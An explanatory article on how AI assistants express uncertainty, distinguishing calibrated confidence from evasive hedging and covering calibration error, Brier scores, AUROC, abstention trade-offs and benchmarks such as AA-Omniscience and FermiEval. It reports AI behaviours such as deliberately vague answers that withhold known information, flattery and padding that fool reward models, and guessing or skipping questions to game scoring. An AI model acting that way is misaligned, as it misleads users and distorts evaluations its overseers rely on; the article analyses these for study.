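# Telling calibrated uncertainty apart from evasive hedging in AI assistants' answers

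## Two ways of not being sure

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude answer many questions they cannot be certain about. Calibrated uncertainty means saying how likely the answer is to be right and what the doubt is about. Evasive hedging means using wording that commits the assistant to less than it could have said, and sometimes to nothing. Both produce sentences full of "may" and "depends", so a reader often cannot tell them apart from the sentence alone.

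Take a homeowner who is keeping the layout of her kitchen and replacing the cabinets. She describes the job to an assistant and asks, "How long will my kitchen renovation take?" It might reply in any of these ways:

- "12 weeks."
- "10 to 16 weeks, about 90% sure, mostly depending on when the cabinets arrive."
- "It varies and depends on many factors."

The answer "12 weeks" gives her a date, so she can invite people to dinner in week 13. If the job takes 15 weeks, the answer was wrong, and she couldn't have known from it how much slack to leave.

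With "10 to 16 weeks" she can arrange to cook elsewhere until week 16 and treat an earlier finish as luck. Because she knows that the cabinets account for most of the spread, she can order them first. This answer can also be wrong, as it would be if the job took 20 weeks. One miss does not discredit the "90%", since a speaker who is 90% sure expects to miss one time in ten. But if the assistant gives a hundred such ranges and forty of them miss, its 90% confidence was too high.

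The answer "It varies" is true whether the builders finish in three weeks or three years. But the person asking already knew that the time varies, and the answer doesn't help her do anything she couldn't do before.

### How developers make an assistant

A language model is first trained to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage, called pretraining, gives the model a great deal of knowledge but does not teach it to answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continuing the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produces George W. Bush, then continues through the governor of Florida and a law on internet gambling to the weekday on which 2009 began. For the subject of confidence, the most important thing pretraining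 provides is a probability for every possible next token at every step.

Developers then train the model on demonstrations, which are requests paired with good responses, until it answers requests instead of continuing the text. Preference tuning comes next. Human or AI raters compare answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers commonly train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjust the assistant towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify. How sure an answer sounds is part of its style, so preference tuning can change it without anyone intending it. The reward model is also only a model of human taste, and Verma (2026) warns in *What Broke & Why* that flattery and padding can fool it.

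Another kind of training, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, replaces a judge's preferences with a program that flattery can't influence. The model attempts a problem several times, the program checks whether the sum is right or the code passes its tests, and the training makes the successful kind of attempt more likely. But Verma adds that the program may check the wrong thing, and then the model gets better at the wrong thing. The check can easily leave out confidence. A program that only compares the final answer with a key gives a wrong answer the same mark whether the model offers it as a guess or a certainty.

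### Where to read a model's confidence

Internal confidence is how strongly the model itself favours an answer. On a multiple-choice question, an experimenter can read it almost directly. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, take the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D as its next token and rescale them to add up to one. Suppose A gets 0.48, the other three letters get 0.32 between them, and the remaining 0.20 goes to tokens that are not answers. The model's confidence in A is 0.48 divided by 0.80, or 0.6.

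Free prose has no such slot. "12 weeks", "twelve weeks" and "about three months" are different strings for much the same answer, and each has its own probability. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, list this among the obstacles, along with the distortions that preference tuning and the settings for generating text introduce into token probabilities. One way round is to ask again. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, put the same question to the model *k* times and count contradictions:

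confidence in answer A = 1 − (number of the *k* answers that contradict A) / *k*

Suppose a model is asked ten times when Barack Obama was born, and the answer being tested is "1961". A reply of "August 4, 1961" counts as agreement. If three of the ten replies name another year, the model's confidence in "1961" is 0.7. This figure measures how consistently the model gives an answer, not whether the answer is true, since a model can make the same mistake all ten times. Repeated sampling also takes more computation, because each sample is a whole new answer. It is still useful because it doesn't require token probabilities, which the companies behind the leading commercial models often don't disclose.

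Hu and colleagues distinguish confidence in one particular answer from uncertainty, which is the spread of belief over all the possible answers. People often confuse the two. In the kitchen example, an assistant may have little confidence in exactly "12 weeks" but still place nearly all of its belief between 10 and 16 weeks. If it reported only its low confidence in the single figure, the homeowner wouldn't learn the narrow range, which she could use to plan.

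Stated confidence is a number that the model writes about its own answer, such as "about 90% sure". It is easy to obtain because the model writes it along with the answer. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the reply, so it is not guaranteed to match the internal figure.

People express their own uncertainty with hedges, which are words or phrases that weaken commitment to a claim, such as "probably" and "I think". Terranova and colleagues trace the study of hedges to the linguist George Lakoff, who argued in 1973 that many concepts have vague boundaries and that hedges can make things fuzzier or less fuzzy. Readers disagree about how much doubt a given hedge conveys, so Terranova and colleagues treat each one as covering a spread of probabilities rather than a single value.

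The three readings can conflict for a single reply. Asked ten times about the kitchen, an assistant might say 12 weeks four times and give answers between 5 and 40 weeks the other six times. In any of the four 12-week replies, it might still write "definitely 12 weeks" and state 95% confidence.

### Four reasons for doubt

Why the assistant is unsure matters to the homeowner as much as how unsure it is, because what she should do next depends on the reason. Yona and colleagues therefore argue against relying on a single confidence score. They want the assistant's wording to show why it is unsure, with "I do not recall" for a gap in knowledge and "it depends on what you meant" for an unclear question.

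Some uncertainty comes from missing information, and more information reduces it. Researchers call this epistemic uncertainty. In the kitchen example, the assistant lacks the cabinet maker's delivery time for this month, but a phone call to the firm would supply it. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model trained mainly on English and then used in a language with little available text, where more data in other languages would help.

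Uncertainty that comes from the world being unpredictable is usually called aleatoric. For example, no phone call can settle whether the plasterer will fall ill in week six. The standard illustration, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also uses, is a fair coin toss. No extra context or training data would support a better forecast of heads than 50%. An assistant that says "50%" has reported everything there is to know, so it isn't hedging in any objectionable sense. Real cases are often mixed. Old wiring behind the kitchen wall is either there or not, but nobody will find out until the plaster comes off.

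The question itself can also be ambiguous. "How long will it take?" could mean the building work alone or the whole project from the first sketch. Homeowners spent an average of 9.6 months planning a kitchen renovation in 2023 and 5.1 months on the building, according to a survey by the home-design company Houzz that appears in News-Press NOW's *Planning renovations*. For Houzz's 2026 study, a cabinet seller's guide, USA Cabinet Store's *How Long Does a Kitchen Remodel Take?*, gives 9.5 and 5.8 months. (These averages include jobs of every size, so they do not contradict 10 to 16 weeks for a modest one.) Two honest assistants could thus answer "about six months" and "about fifteen months" for the same average project without disagreeing about any fact. Some authors classify ambiguity as aleatoric uncertainty, on the grounds that several answers are equally valid. It is worth treating separately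 because, unlike with the coin, the assistant can address it by asking which she meant or by answering for each reading.

The last source of uncertainty is values. Suppose she asks whether oak doors are worth five more weeks without a kitchen. The assistant could know every price and delivery date and still have no single right answer, because the choice depends on how much she cares about oak and how much she minds the wait. It can set out what she would gain and give up, and say which way it leans, but a percentage would be inappropriate. Yona and colleagues describe a related kind of doubt, which they call normative, where the model may be unsure how it is supposed to behave, for instance whether it should offer an opinion at all.

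"It depends" can be an honest start to a reply in any of these cases, but the homeowner also needs to know what it depends on. If she hears that it depends mostly on when the cabinets arrive, she knows where the doubt lies. She can't learn that from "depends on many factors", which would fit almost any question equally well.

### Calibration, abstention and evasion

An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives at 70% confidence, 70% are correct, as are 40% of those it gives at 40% and 95% of those it gives at 95%. When it gives ranges at 90% confidence, nine in ten contain the true value. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single answer, so someone with the records of a thousand kitchens can check it, but the homeowner, who has one kitchen, cannot.

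Abstention is declining to answer, as in "I don't know how long your renovation will take." The user gets no estimate, but she learns that she must look elsewhere, and she will not mistake the reply for advice. However, she also misses anything useful the assistant did know.

Evasive hedging is hedging or vagueness that does not reflect the model's uncertainty and gives the user less information than the model could have given. The same words can therefore be evasive from one assistant and harmless from another, and the reply alone does not show which. Suppose an assistant replies "it varies", and an experimenter then presses it ten times for its best guess. If the guesses all fall between 10 and 16 weeks, the assistant left out information it could have given. If they range from three weeks to two years, it had very little to tell the user, and "it varies" was at worst a clumsy way of abstaining.

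A reply can also be evasive while containing a definite fact. "Water may boil at around 100°C at sea level, though it is best to consult an expert" attaches doubt to something the model would repeat every time. A model may hedge like this without any motive, because its training happened to favour cautious phrasing. Developers tend to single out deliberate evasion, however. For example, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) asks Anthropic's model for calibrated uncertainty and counts deliberately vague answers as a breach of honesty.

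### Why vagueness tempts a speaker who is judged on errors

A claim can be wrong only if it rules something out. "12 weeks" rules out every other duration, "10 to 16 weeks" rules out fewer, "between a week and five years" hardly any, and "it varies" none. Each of these claims implies the next, and a claim is never more probable than one it implies, so a vaguer answer never raises the chance of error. If a closed hand holds one to ten beans, with each number equally likely, a guess at the exact number is right one time in ten, a guess of "odd" or "even" is right half the time, and "some beans" is always right. Fortune-tellers have long used this by predicting that something will happen without saying when.

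Now suppose a judge gives the speaker a penalty *c* for each error and no penalty for an unhelpful answer. The expected penalty for a claim is *c* times the probability that the claim is wrong. A claim that excludes nothing can't be wrong, so its expected penalty is zero, and a specific claim can match that only if the speaker is certain of it. A speaker who is less than certain therefore does best by saying nothing that could be false. The argument doesn't assume that the speaker is cowardly or cunning, and it applies to a weather forecaster or a press officer as much as to a language model. If training applies the penalty, a model's answers can drift this way even if the model doesn't understand the argument.

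The conclusion depends heavily on how the judge scores answers. A builder who told every customer "it varies" would lose work to one who named a range, because customers penalize useless answers as well as wrong ones. A judge who rewards right answers but treats wrong ones and "I don't know" alike encourages guessing instead. Hu and colleagues criticize the right-or-wrong scoring that dominates language model testing for this reason. An assistant can face both kinds of judge, so it can bluff on a quiz and give a vague answer to a delicate question without contradiction.

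The obvious fix is to penalize vagueness directly, as the interval score does by adding the width of a stated range to a penalty for missing the true value. Under such a rule, "between a week and five years" gets a large penalty for its width. "It varies" gives no range to measure, so whoever keeps the score must also decide how much to penalize answers like that.

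## Why calibration alone does not make an answer informative

A stated probability can be as uninformative as "it varies". Suppose an assistant answers 100 factual questions, gets 60 right, and adds "60% sure" to every answer. Its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is calibrated. But the number doesn't help a user tell which 60 answers to rely on, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

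The formal definition of calibration lets this through. Write *c* for the confidence an assistant states in an answer, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The assistant is calibrated if, for every value of *c* that it uses,

P(*y* = 1 | stated confidence is *c*) = *c*

An assistant is calibrated if, at each level of confidence it states, that confidence matches how often its answers are correct. Calibration does not require more than one level, so an assistant that always states the same confidence can be calibrated.

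### The reliability diagram and the calibration error

Researchers check calibration with a reliability diagram. They sort answers into bins by stated confidence, for example ten percentage points wide, and plot each bin's share of right answers against its average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, as when only 80% of the answers given at 90% confidence are right.

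The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, and bins with more answers count for more:

expected calibration error = sum over bins of (share of all answers in the bin) × |share right in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Say a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. It gives another 40 at 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. Its calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the answers, which is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

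Calibration error can make a model look better than it is. Opposite mistakes within a bin cancel out. If the answers at 71% confidence are right 81% of the time, and an equal number at 79% are right 69% of the time, the bin's average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so its error is zero. High accuracy can also keep the error low when confidence is uninformative. A model that attaches "95% sure" to every answer and is right 93% of the time has a calibration error of only 0.02, although its confidence never varies. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in tests of up to 20 models on science and arithmetic questions. It shows two reliability diagrams, one in which confidence clearly rises with correctness and one in which the two are unrelated, and the second has the lower calibration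 error. The paper advises researchers to publish the diagram beside the number. This matters more as models improve, because a uniform "95%" comes closer to being calibrated.

### Two calibrated models

Model A answers 100 questions, assigns 60% confidence to every answer, and gets 60 right. Model B answers the same questions and also gets 60 right, but it assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Both models have a calibration error of zero.

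A user with time to check 50 answers has to pick them at random with A, because every answer is marked 60%, and she will catch about 20 of the 40 errors. With B, she can check the answers marked 30% and catch 35. An assistant that puts "I may be wrong, but" in front of every sentence is like A, because the warning doesn't help her decide which sentences to check. Yona and colleagues use the same constant 60% to illustrate that a confidence score can be perfectly calibrated and still have no power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

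The Brier score does tell the two models apart. It is named after Glenn Brier, a meteorologist who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950, and it averages the squared distance between confidence and outcome:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²

Lower scores are better. A scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 on each of its 60 right answers and 0.6² = 0.36 on each of its 40 wrong ones, for an average of 0.24. B scores 0.01 on each of its 45 right answers at 90% confidence and 0.81 on each of the 5 wrong ones. At 30% confidence, it scores 0.49 on each of 15 right answers and 0.09 on each of 35 wrong ones. Its overall average is 0.15.

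### Why honesty minimizes the Brier score

A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring stated probabilities under which a speaker gets the best expected score by reporting their true belief. Suppose a speaker believes an answer is right with probability *p* and states *c*. The expected Brier penalty is

*p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*²

= (*c* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The speaker cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), and (*c* − *p*)² is zero only when *c* = *p*, so stating the true belief is the single best choice.

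The squaring matters because if the penalty were the plain distance between *c* and *y*, a speaker who was 60% sure would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying so and only 0.40 for claiming certainty. Exaggerating would lower the expected penalty whenever the speaker thought the answer more likely right than wrong.

*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) points out that expected calibration error is not a proper scoring rule either. B could replace all its 90s and 30s with 60s and keep its calibration error of zero, even though its scores would no longer show which answers were doubtful. Its Brier score would worsen from 0.15 to 0.24. This difference is one reason developers who want to train for honest confidence base their rewards on proper scoring rules.

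The same algebra splits the Brier score into parts, a result that another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, published in 1973. Group the answers by stated confidence. In group *k*, let *c*ₖ be the confidence and *o*ₖ the share that turned out right, and let *o* be the share right overall. Replacing *p* with *o*ₖ in the proof gives an average penalty in the group of (*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² + *o*ₖ(1 − *o*ₖ). Averaging over all the answers and rearranging the last term gives

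Brier score = average of (*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − average of (*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*)

The term (*c*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² measures calibration and is zero for both models. The term with the minus sign is called resolution. It is larger when accuracy differs more between groups, and it is zero for a model that hedges every answer equally. The base-rate term *o*(1 − *o*) depends only on the share of answers that are right.

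| | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

The base-rate term makes it risky to compare Brier scores between models of different accuracy. A model that is right 95% of the time and assigns 95% confidence to every answer scores about 0.05, far better than B, even though its resolution is zero.

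### Discrimination and the AUROC

Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of right answers a user would accept against the share of wrong answers they would accept, at every confidence threshold. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half.

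For A, every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance. B has 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs. In 45 × 35 = 1,575 of them, the right answer has 90% and the wrong one 30%. Another 750 are ties, and in the remaining 75 the wrong answer has the higher number. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or about 0.81.

The AUROC cannot replace calibration, because it depends only on the order of the numbers. If B said "9%" and "3%" in place of "90%" and "30%", its AUROC would stay at 0.81, but its users would badly underestimate how often it was right. Someone with B's past record could fix this by checking how often its answers were right at each stated confidence and relabelling the numbers to match. Relabelling can't help A, because it would only replace one constant with another. Poor calibration is often a fault in the labels, whereas poor discrimination means that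 the confidence score itself lacks the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

A confidence estimator can have good calibration and a good AUROC without distinguishing right from wrong answers to the same question. Xia and colleagues simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and gave every answer to a question the same confidence, equal to the chance that an answer to a question that hard would be right. This estimator had a calibration error of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, even though its confidence depended only on the difficulty of the question. A real model with the same fault could give a birth year as 1961 on one occasion and 1963 on another, with 70% confidence both times. Xia and colleagues also tested five ways of estimating confidence on nine language models. They found that methods with good calibration or discrimination often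 gave different numbers after a harmless rewording of the prompt, or nearly the same number when the answer changed.

### What it costs to abstain

How much an assistant loses by declining to answer when it is unsure depends on its discrimination. If B answers only the questions where it is 90% confident, its errors fall from 40 to 5, but it gives up 15 of its 60 right answers. A can only answer all 100 questions or none.

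Yona and colleagues argue that real language models can't distinguish their correct answers from their wrong ones well enough to abstain without withholding many correct answers. They reviewed published AUROC values for factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. One method, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, a task that involves many obscure facts.

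To test the effect of such values, they simulated confidence scores for 25,000 answers, 75% of them right. Right answers tended to score higher than wrong ones, but the scores overlapped widely, as they do in measurements from real models. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty would come from discrimination. The AUROC was 0.71. Raising the confidence threshold for answering until wrong answers fell from 25% of all questions to 5% also discarded 52% of the right answers.

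Out of 100 questions, the model started with 75 right and 25 wrong and ended with 36 right, 5 wrong and 59 unanswered. It therefore lost about half of its right answers, and about one in eight of the 41 answers it gave was still wrong. A user might expect "a 5% error rate" to mean that one answer in twenty is wrong. Under the score distributions that Yona and colleagues assumed, meeting that standard would lose about 97% of the right answers, although a result this extreme depends heavily on the exact shapes of those distributions.

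An assistant that better discriminates between its right and wrong answers can withhold fewer right ones for the same cut in errors. At an AUROC of 0.85, it still withholds about 28% of them. That share falls below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which Yona and colleagues say no method has reached on knowledge-intensive questions. They conclude that an assistant should often give its doubtful answers with a hedge that matches its confidence instead of withholding them.

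The 52% figure comes from invented data, and Yona and colleagues themselves call the claim that models fundamentally lack the missing information a conjecture. They support it with several observations. Probes, small classifiers trained to detect from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true, generalize poorly to new kinds of statement. Models also produce some false answers with high internal confidence. And in 2025 Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to deliberate safety violations, but the habit did not carry over to hallucinations, meaning false answers that a model presents as fact. That result would make sense if models have no internal trace of these errors.

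Yona and colleagues consider the objection that models have an internal signal of which statements are true, but current probes are not good enough to detect it. On this view, training a model to predict text favors encoding which statements are true, so researchers should keep looking with better probes. Yona and colleagues answer that this requires a strong assumption, that one internal representation of truth covers even the most obscure facts.

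The published AUROC values cannot settle whether the conjecture is true. Each measures how much information one method extracted from one model, so it is only a lower bound on the information the model contains. GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are also several generations old. A probe that reached an AUROC of 0.95 on obscure facts from subjects it was not trained on would refute the conjecture, but the failure of current probes to do so only makes it more plausible.

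Hu and colleagues instead want calibration to become a primary target of both evaluation and training, with calibration figures in every benchmark report. The disagreement is partly about words, since they also use "calibration" to cover a model's ability to judge when to answer, look something up or hand over to a person, which requires discrimination. But a developer who adopted only the narrow measure of calibration could satisfy it with model A. A calibration error is worth little unless it is reported with an AUROC or a resolution figure.

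### How benchmarks score "I don't know"

Factual benchmarks that let a model decline to answer show how developers handle the trade-off in practice. Leaving aside partial answers, a model gets each question right, gets it wrong or leaves it unanswered, and its ranking depends on how the benchmark combines these three counts into a score.

SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions from Google, uses the F1 score, which Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page explains is the harmonic mean of the share right among all questions and the share right among those the model attempted. This score penalizes guessing surprisingly little. If B answers everything, both shares are 0.60 and so is its F1. If it answers only the 50 questions it is confident about, the shares are 0.45 and 0.90, and the F1 is still 0.60, even though B has avoided 35 errors. An extra guess raises the F1 whenever its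 chance of being right exceeds half the current score, so a model with an F1 of 0.60 gains from any guess that is more than 30% likely to be right. As this scoring would lead one to expect, most of the leading models Yona and colleagues plotted on this benchmark seldom declined and made many errors. The models with fewer errors declined much more, and no model combined high accuracy with few errors.

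AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones and does not penalize declining. A guess therefore raises the expected score only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. B scores 20 if it answers everything and 40 if it declines when unsure.

Net scores have risen quickly. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that even the leading models scored only slightly above zero, so they were wrong almost as often as right. In a later version of the table, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, with 57% right, but its net score of 20 implies that it answered 37% wrongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest net score, 33. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 reached 40, and Artificial Analysis (2026) attributed the gain mainly to higher accuracy. Among models with public weights, accuracy tends to rise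 with size. This fits the view of Yona and colleagues that most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and little from models getting better at distinguishing the questions they can answer from those they can't.

The autumn 2026 results complicate that view. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate, according to benchmarks. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), which dropped questions most models had come to answer correctly, gives Carbon the highest net score, 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its share of wrong answers is 68 − 46 = 22%.

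Carbon's accuracy can be calculated from its net score of 54 and its hallucination rate of 11%. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model answered wrongly, out of all those it answered wrongly, answered in part or declined. Together, the two figures imply that Carbon answered about 59% of the questions correctly and a little under 5% wrongly. The other rows of the table come from the same arithmetic. Where the published figures determine only a limit, the table gives that limit.

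| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at least 16% | 48 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | under 50% | at most 4% | about half or more | at most 46 |

(The percentages are rounded. They predate Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.)

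Excluding partial answers, Fable 5.1 gives a definite answer to about 90% of the questions, and roughly a quarter of those answers are wrong. Carbon gives a definite answer to about 63%, and about 7% of those are wrong. Carbon serves a user better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone looking up a drug dose would therefore prefer Carbon, while Fable 5.1 would suit someone playing a pub quiz.

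Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in the table, at 4%, but not the highest net score, because it answers fewer than half the questions correctly. A model can know very little and still have a low hallucination rate, since one that declined every question would have a rate of 0%.

These figures can change without a model becoming better at recognizing its errors. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 when it must answer from memory. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower. Lowering the confidence threshold for answering can produce that pattern by itself. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the whole curve of right answers against errors instead of a single point on it.

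Carbon's result is harder to explain by a shift in the threshold. Suppose it would get 75% right if it had to answer everything, which is where the simulation starts and is more than any model in the table achieves. By declining, it would then have cut its errors from 25% to 5% and lost 16 of its 75 right answers, or 21%. In the simulation, the same cut loses 28% of right answers even with an AUROC of 0.85, so Carbon would be discriminating better than the whole range that Yona and colleagues took from the literature. If its accuracy without abstention is below 75%, it has lost even fewer right answers, and the case for better discrimination is stronger. If its accuracy is much higher, say 90%, that case fails, because Carbon is withholding about a third of its right answers to avoid only five errors per hundred questions.

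AA-Omniscience does not record what a model would have answered when it declined, so we can only guess how often those answers would have been right. Since August 27, 2026, Epoch AI has collected such answers by telling every model it runs on SimpleQA Verified not to abstain. It has retired its earlier scores, and its results now measure knowledge alone. Running the same model on the same questions with and without that instruction would show how many right answers the model withholds for each error it avoids.

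## Numerical ranges and coarser answers

A stated range such as "10 to 16 weeks, 90% sure" can miss the true value, or it can be so wide that the homeowner learns nothing from it. Coverage measures the first failure. It is the share of stated ranges that contain the true value, and it should be about 90% for ranges stated at 90% confidence. Width, the distance from the bottom of the range to the top, measures the second failure.

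Scoring ranges on coverage alone rewards vagueness. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) points out that a model would have perfect coverage if its every range ran from minus infinity to plus infinity. Coverage of 100% is too high for ranges stated at 90%, but a model could hit 90% exactly by giving the infinite range nine times out of ten and an impossible one, such as "minus five to minus four weeks", the tenth time. Its ranges would then be calibrated but useless, like the answers of an assistant that attaches "60% sure" to everything.

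### The interval score

In 1972 the statistician Robert Winkler proposed a score that counts both failures. Let α be the chance of a miss that the stated confidence allows, which is 0.10 for a 90% range. Then

interval score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the range misses the true value

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero if the range contains the truth. For 90% ranges, 2/α is 20, so missing by one week costs as much as 20 weeks of extra width. Suppose the kitchen takes 12 weeks:

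| Stated range | Width | Penalty for missing | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 16 weeks | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 8 to 11 weeks | 3 | 20 × 1 = 20 | 23 |
| 0 to 100 weeks | 100 | 0 | 100 |

"It varies" rules out no duration, so it can only be scored fairly as the widest possible range. The answer scores 260 if the judge decides that no kitchen takes longer than five years (260 weeks), and infinity if the judge sets no limit.

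Leaving such replies out of the average makes a model that skips hard questions look more accurate than it is. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate population statistics and excluded replies without usable numbers. One model, DeepSeek-Reasoner, ran out of its small thinking budget on 89% of the questions and returned nothing. Its median error on the rest was 6%. With a larger budget, it answered every question and its median error was 24%. The blanks were accidental, but a model that left them on purpose would look better for the same reason.

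The factor 2/α makes the interval score a proper scoring rule, so an honest range gets the best expected score. Suppose the assistant raises the top of its range from 16 weeks to 17. The extra week adds 1 to the score for certain, and it takes 20 off the penalty if the job runs past week 17. The change therefore improves the expected score whenever the assistant thinks such an overrun is more than 5% likely. The same reasoning applies at the bottom of the range. The best 90% range therefore leaves a 5% chance, by the assistant's own estimate, that the job takes longer than the range and a 5% chance that it takes less time.

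In a test that mixes questions about kitchens and national budgets, an error of a million dollars would outweigh every error measured in weeks. Qin and Andriushchenko therefore first take logarithms of the range's endpoints and the true value, so that the width depends on the ratio between the endpoints. A range of 10 to 16 weeks then has the same width as one of 10 to 16 billion dollars.

### FermiEval

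Fermi questions are about the rough size of something few people have measured, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) took such questions from the Science Olympiad, a school competition, and built a benchmark called FermiEval with 500 test questions. Each answer is a power of ten, and the models had to give a range between two powers of ten at a confidence level stated in the prompt.

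The main tests used GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-cost Grok model. When the prompt asked for 99% ranges, only about 65% of the ranges contained the true answer. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly raised this share. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% when the prompt asked for 90% ranges, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%.

The interval scores, where lower is better, show how serious this is. At the 99% level, 2/α is 200, so missing by one power of ten adds 200 points to the score. Every answer in the set lies between 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and 10¹⁰⁰, so a model that always gave that whole span would never miss and would score 200. The three models averaged 293, which is worse than they would have scored by always giving that span, an answer about as uninformative as "it varies". At the 90% level they averaged 29, so their ranges were far more useful than the whole span, although still too narrow.

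GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities reflected more uncertainty than its stated ranges did. Epstein and colleagues took the probability the model gave each possible power of ten, added up the most likely powers until their total probability passed the target level, and used the range from the smallest of these powers to the largest. Coverage rose to 85%, 89% and 90% at the 90%, 95% and 99% levels. The interval score improved at 95% and 99% but got worse at 90%, where the added penalty for wider ranges was larger than the reduction in penalties for misses.

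### Correcting ranges with past results

Someone with a record of an assistant's earlier ranges can correct new ones without changing the assistant. The technique, conformal prediction, works like this for 90% ranges:

1. Collect ranges that the assistant gave for finished jobs, say 99 kitchens, along with the true durations.
2. For each kitchen, record how far the true duration fell outside the range. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
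3. Sort the 99 distances from smallest to largest.
4. Pick the one in position 0.90 × (99 + 1) = 90, rounding up if the result is not a whole number.
5. Move both ends of every new range outwards by that distance.

If the 90th distance is three weeks, "10 to 16 weeks" becomes "7 to 19 weeks". If the assistant had been too cautious, the distance would be negative and the ranges would shrink. However poor the original ranges were, the corrected ones will contain the truth at least 90% of the time, as long as the new jobs are like the old ones. The guarantee doesn't hold if a correction learned from kitchens is applied to loft conversions. It is also an average over all jobs, so coverage could be 98% for small kitchens and 70% for large ones.

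In FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the target at every level. It cut the average interval score by 25% for 90% ranges and by 59%, from 293 to 119, for 99% ranges.

Adding the same distance to every range ignores the assistant's information about which jobs were harder to predict. Hobor and colleagues instead stretched each range in proportion to its width. They divided each past error by the width of the stated range, found the ratio that covered enough of the past cases, and applied it to new ones. If the ratio is 1.5, an estimate of 13 weeks with a range of 10 to 16 becomes 13 plus or minus 9 weeks, and an estimate of 12.5 weeks with a range of 12 to 13 becomes 12.5 plus or minus 1.5. This method also works when the answers range from percentages to salaries, for which no single distance would make sense.

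Either way, the correction fixes the widths of the ranges on average, just as relabelling fixes percentages on average. It adds no information about the homeowner's kitchen that the assistant's original range left out.

### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for the flat coverage that they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has a full probability distribution over possible answers but, on each reply, uses only a random continuous part of it and treats that part as the whole.

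If the stretch always holds 65% of the model's belief, then a model asked for a 99% range gives 99% of the stretch, which is 0.99 × 0.65, or about 64% of its full belief. When asked for a 90% range, it gives 0.90 × 0.65, or about 59%. Coverage therefore can't exceed 65% at any requested level. GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64% are close to the calculated 59%, 62% and 64%.

The hypothesis also suggests a remedy. If each reply shows a different part of the honest range, someone could ask the same question many times and combine the replies. For a 90% range, they would take the 5th percentile of the lower ends and the 95th percentile of the upper ends. Epstein and colleagues prove that, if the hypothesis is true, these percentiles converge on the ends of the honest range.

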